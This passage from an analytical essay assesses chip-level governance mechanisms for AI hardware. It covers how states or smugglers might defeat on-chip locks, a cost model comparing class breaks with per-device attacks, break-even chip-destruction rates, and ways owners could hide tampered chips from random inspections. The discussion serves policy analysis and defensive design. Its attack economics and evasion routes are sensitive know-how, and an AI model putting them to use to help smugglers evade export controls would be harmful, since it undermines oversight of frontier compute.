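Rohlf expects states to spend far more on attacking AI chips than jailbreakers spend on iPhones. A state can buy large numbers of chips to experiment on, extract the firmware and search it for flaws. It can also try to steal the source code from the manufacturer or from the engineers' own devices. Rohlf therefore thinks designers should assume that an adversary will find and exploit every flaw. He concludes that a mechanism will have long-term value only if it is nearly perfect and the attacker's costs rise with every chip.

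That assumption is sensible for a designer but probably too pessimistic as a forecast. The PlayStation 3's signing mistake took four years to become public, even though many people wanted to break the console. A state, with more money, might have found it sooner, but even a two-year delay would matter for a chip that is most valuable when new.

Rohlf also points out that every chip covered by the export rules needs the mechanism, since an adversary would otherwise buy chips without it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace those without it in frontier development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. A firmware update could be much quicker, but would rely on whatever hardware security the chips already had.

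Some problems would remain even if nobody broke the hardware. Ansari summarises several raised by Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power. Heim and colleagues compare AI developers to money launderers, who split a large payment into small ones to avoid a bank's reporting threshold. A developer could likewise divide a training run among several cloud companies so that none sees enough to report it. Heim and colleagues also judged that trusted execution environments could not yet verify a workload in detail unless somebody looked at the customer's code or data.

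Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield warn that intrusive controls could infringe civil liberties, and that centralising control of computing power could entrench inequalities of power. These concerns apply more to licences and workload checks than to location checks, which reveal little about what a customer is doing. A customer also cannot hide where the chips are by splitting up a training run.

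### When security is good enough

Petrie and Aarne reply to worries about determined attackers that a mechanism only has to make cheating not worthwhile "for most actors in most circumstances", even if some attacks succeed. They would combine protection in the chip with random inspections, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers, so that a cheat who got past one of these might still fail.

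Their historical example, the Biological Weapons Convention, is a poor choice. They credit its impromptu inspections with making secret violations harder, but it has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining.

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an earlier proposal for the kind of hardware Petrie and Aarne describe, set a stricter standard. It argued that rules would work only if governments could be sure that no credible attempt to break them would succeed. Otherwise, each side would worry mainly about the other getting ahead.

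The right standard depends on the purpose. Export controls aim to reduce how much computing power a rival has, so a mechanism that stops 80% of smuggled chips achieves most of what its designers wanted. A treaty that bans training above a certain size could fail because of a single violator with enough chips, so stopping most actors helps little if the exception is the state that the treaty was meant to restrain.

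Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for software weaknesses, which signed firmware and secure boot can address. Well-resourced groups in permissive countries could use glitching or measure a chip's power use to learn its keys. States could open chips and edit their circuits. Ansari wants hardware that makes cheating more expensive than complying for companies and other non-state groups. For states, Ansari wants tampering to leave evidence, treating this as a more realistic goal than tamper-proof hardware.

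The consumer record supports the general idea but not the distinction between companies and better-resourced groups. Any company could afford the equipment to glitch an AMD processor or carry out the TEE.fail attack. A company would be deterred by the chance that an employee or inspector would report the attack, which depends more on the country than on the company's budget.

Some hardware resists more serious attacks. Petrie and Aarne found four devices from IBM and Private Machines with the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody has publicly broken them, though researchers broke an older IBM device. These are specialised security modules, and nobody has adapted their protection to a chip that gives off as much heat as a B200, which can reach 1,200 watts. O'Gara and colleagues still list protection against well-resourced attackers as an open challenge.

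### What an attack would cost

The cost of attacking n chips is approximately

total = F + n(m + pL)

F is the fixed cost, m is the work on each chip, p is the chance of ruining the chip, and L is the price of a replacement. The table uses $85,000 for L, the higher of the two US prices for a B300. The other inputs are assumptions.

| | Class break | Per-device attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed cost, F (assumed) | $50 million | $5 million |
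| Work per chip, m (assumed) | $10 | $1,500 |
| Chance of ruining a chip, p (assumed) | 0 | 10% |
| Total for 100 chips | $50 million | $6 million |
| Cost per chip for 100 chips | $500,000 | $60,000 |
| Total for 100,000 chips | $51 million | $1.005 billion |
| Cost per chip for 100,000 chips | $510 | $10,050 |

Spread over 100 chips, the class break costs more per chip than the $340,000 margin on each, so a small smuggler would not develop it. That smuggler might still buy it from somebody who had, as players buy cheats they could not write themselves. The per-device attack is cheaper than the class break for up to about 4,500 chips, a range that includes a cluster the size of the one DeepSeek used for V3.

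For 100,000 chips, the per-device attack costs about 20 times as much as the class break. But that is still only 3% of the margin on each chip, so meeting Rohlf's condition would not by itself deter smugglers.

The most promising way to raise the cost per unlocked chip is to make the attack likely to ruin the chip. Suppose a smuggler buys locked B300s for $85,000 each, spends $1,500 on unlocking each one, and sells those that survive for $425,000. The smuggler would break even if the attack ruined about 80% of them. At the resale price reported in June, about $143,000 per chip, the break-even point would be about 40%. Both percentages leave out the cost of developing the attack and smuggling the chips, so somewhat lower failure rates would be enough to make smuggling unprofitable. But an enclosure that destroyed one chip in ten would deter few smugglers at either price.

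Ansari considers it economically implausible for anyone, even a state, to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time, but that depends on how many thousands. If each chip needed 40 hours at the $350 an hour that Tarnovsky paid for a microscope, the work would cost $14,000 per chip, which is affordable when the chip sells for $425,000. Equipment would be the tighter limit. Working through 100,000 chips in a year would take more than 450 machines running day and night, while 2,048 chips would take about ten.

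China already has people with some of the skills needed to tamper with AI chips physically. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) found independent repair shops there that salvage parts from dead circuit boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand. This work is easier than defeating a tamper-responsive enclosure, and the investigation doesn't report how many parts the shops ruin.

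*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes scattering security circuits across the chip, which would raise m. Ansari doubts that each circuit, at about 40,000 transistors, has room for defences against glitching and power measurement. But 10,000 of these circuits would use only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, so the designers could probably make each one larger.

Nobody has published good values of m or p for the best enclosures, so nobody can say whether an enclosure would make smuggling unprofitable. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat today's enclosures, but find it hard to estimate the cost per device. A government could measure m and p by paying a skilled team to attack 200 enclosed chips and recording the hours spent and the chips lost.

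### What random inspections can find

If an owner has tampered with 1% of its chips, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The same 300 checks work almost equally well for a data centre with 10,000 chips and a company with a million, because the total barely matters when it is much larger than 300. This partly answers Ansari's concern that inspections take too much labour to use widely. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance is about three divided by the share of chips tampered with, so a share of 0.1% would require about 3,000 checks.

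If inspectors recognise only half of the tampered chips they examine, 300 checks give them a 78% chance of finding at least one, and they need about 600 checks to bring that chance back to 95%. Inspectors could realistically miss tampering, because Petrie and Aarne report that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken.

Inspection fails if the owner hides the tampered chips. If a company keeps 1,000 tampered chips in a building that inspectors don't know about, checking every chip in its official data centre won't reveal them. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* describes chips that no owner would have declared to a US inspector.

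Inspectors can make hiding chips harder by choosing serial numbers from the manufacturer's sales records and asking the owner to produce those chips. A missing chip then counts against the owner, who would have to hand over broken chips to prove they had failed. Astral Codex Ten defends a similar scheme in Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would all register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Plan A would eventually give each government a way to halt the chips, but would use cruder kill switches until that technology was ready.

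A register can't account for chips that smugglers diverted before it began. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, but power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. An owner could also hide the chips by spreading them over many small sites, though at present that would make training much less efficient. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

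Ansari models inspections on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks declared nuclear material, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors can pick it up at a border, whereas a smuggled GPU looks much like other electronics. The agency also needs the consent of the countries it inspects.

Inspections restrain a country only while it consents to them. North Korea expelled International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A government that openly left an AI treaty would not care whether inspections could find its tampered chips. Only hardware that disabled itself, or a licence that the government couldn't forge, would limit its use of them. Evidence of tampering would at best give other countries time to respond.

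### Whether AI makes past survival times a poor guide

Attackers broke several well-known designs in 2026, and they used AI in at least the attacks on the Xbox One and the Switch 2. If AI is why these breaks came so close together, a new design as strong as the Xbox One's might not last twelve years.

But these cases don't measure how much AI speeds up an attack. The Switch 2 lasted 16 months before its first public jailbreak, and the original Switch lasted 13. Nintendo had presumably improved its security in the meantime, so AI may have shortened a delay that would otherwise have been much longer, though one console isn't enough evidence to tell.

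AI may speed up discovery most for flaws that leave traces in public data. It took people four or five years to report Sony's repeated random number and the ROCA flaw, but an AI system could check a new chip's signatures and keys for such patterns the day the chip went on sale. The manufacturer would catch the same mistakes if it tested the chip better before selling it.

A weakness in the cryptography would be harder to recover from. Ansari notes that if a cryptographic method built into a chip's hardware becomes insecure, the owner has to replace the hardware. Petrie and Aarne want their checking processor to use signatures that a quantum computer couldn't forge. It would also be sensible to let each chip switch between two unrelated signature methods, so that one mathematical discovery couldn't defeat them all.

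Firmware is probably more exposed. Ansari cites research in which automated tools rediscovered flaws in small trusted execution environments that people had found by hand. Those tools use mathematics to work out what a program can do and are not language models, but they can do some work that used to need an expert. Mike Malone, in *After Mythos*, argues that AI is quickly shrinking the time companies have to deal with a flaw, and that they should respond by tying credentials to hardware. His company, Smallstep, sells products for doing so. Tying credentials to hardware doesn't always protect them, since researchers this year used only software to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Milan processors.

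Defenders can use the same tools, and they have the advantage before a chip goes into production because they have the source code and circuit designs and can fix whatever they find. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia appears to have formally verified some of the security code on its GPUs, that is, proved mathematically that the code does what its specification requires. AI could reduce the work involved enough to extend such proofs to much more of the firmware. The proofs would not protect against glitching, which defeated the Xbox One.

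After production, attackers gain more, because they can search the same unchangeable boot ROM again with each new AI model. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security practitioner's blog, says that confidential computing's list of known vulnerabilities grows every year. Outside researchers who might warn the manufacturer are often at a disadvantage. In a post about server management chips and security modules, the blog explains that manufacturers rarely publish the firmware for security modules and often encrypt it, sometimes with one key for a whole product line. A determined attacker who recovers the key can give the firmware to an AI system, but honest researchers without the key can't. Open-source firmware, which Petrie and Aarne favour, would let both search the same code.

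The record could also understate how secure AI chips can be. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on a forum for cryptocurrency developers, argues that attacks on server memory succeeded because few customers had wanted strong protection, not because it was impossible. Intel's decision to drop its stronger memory protection fits this argument. If a government required such protection for AI chips, manufacturers might make the chips much harder to break than the servers that researchers broke in 2025. The added protection would still make the chips slower or more expensive.

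In the cost model, AI mostly reduces F, because it can search code and plan experiments but can't easily open thousands of chips. If AI cut F by 90%, the cost of a class break used on 100 chips would fall from $500,000 to $50,000 per chip, well below the margin on a B300. The per-device attack on 100,000 chips would still cost about $1 billion. Designers who expect AI to keep improving therefore have more reason to make attackers do physical work on every chip, and to make that work destroy most of the chips it is tried on.
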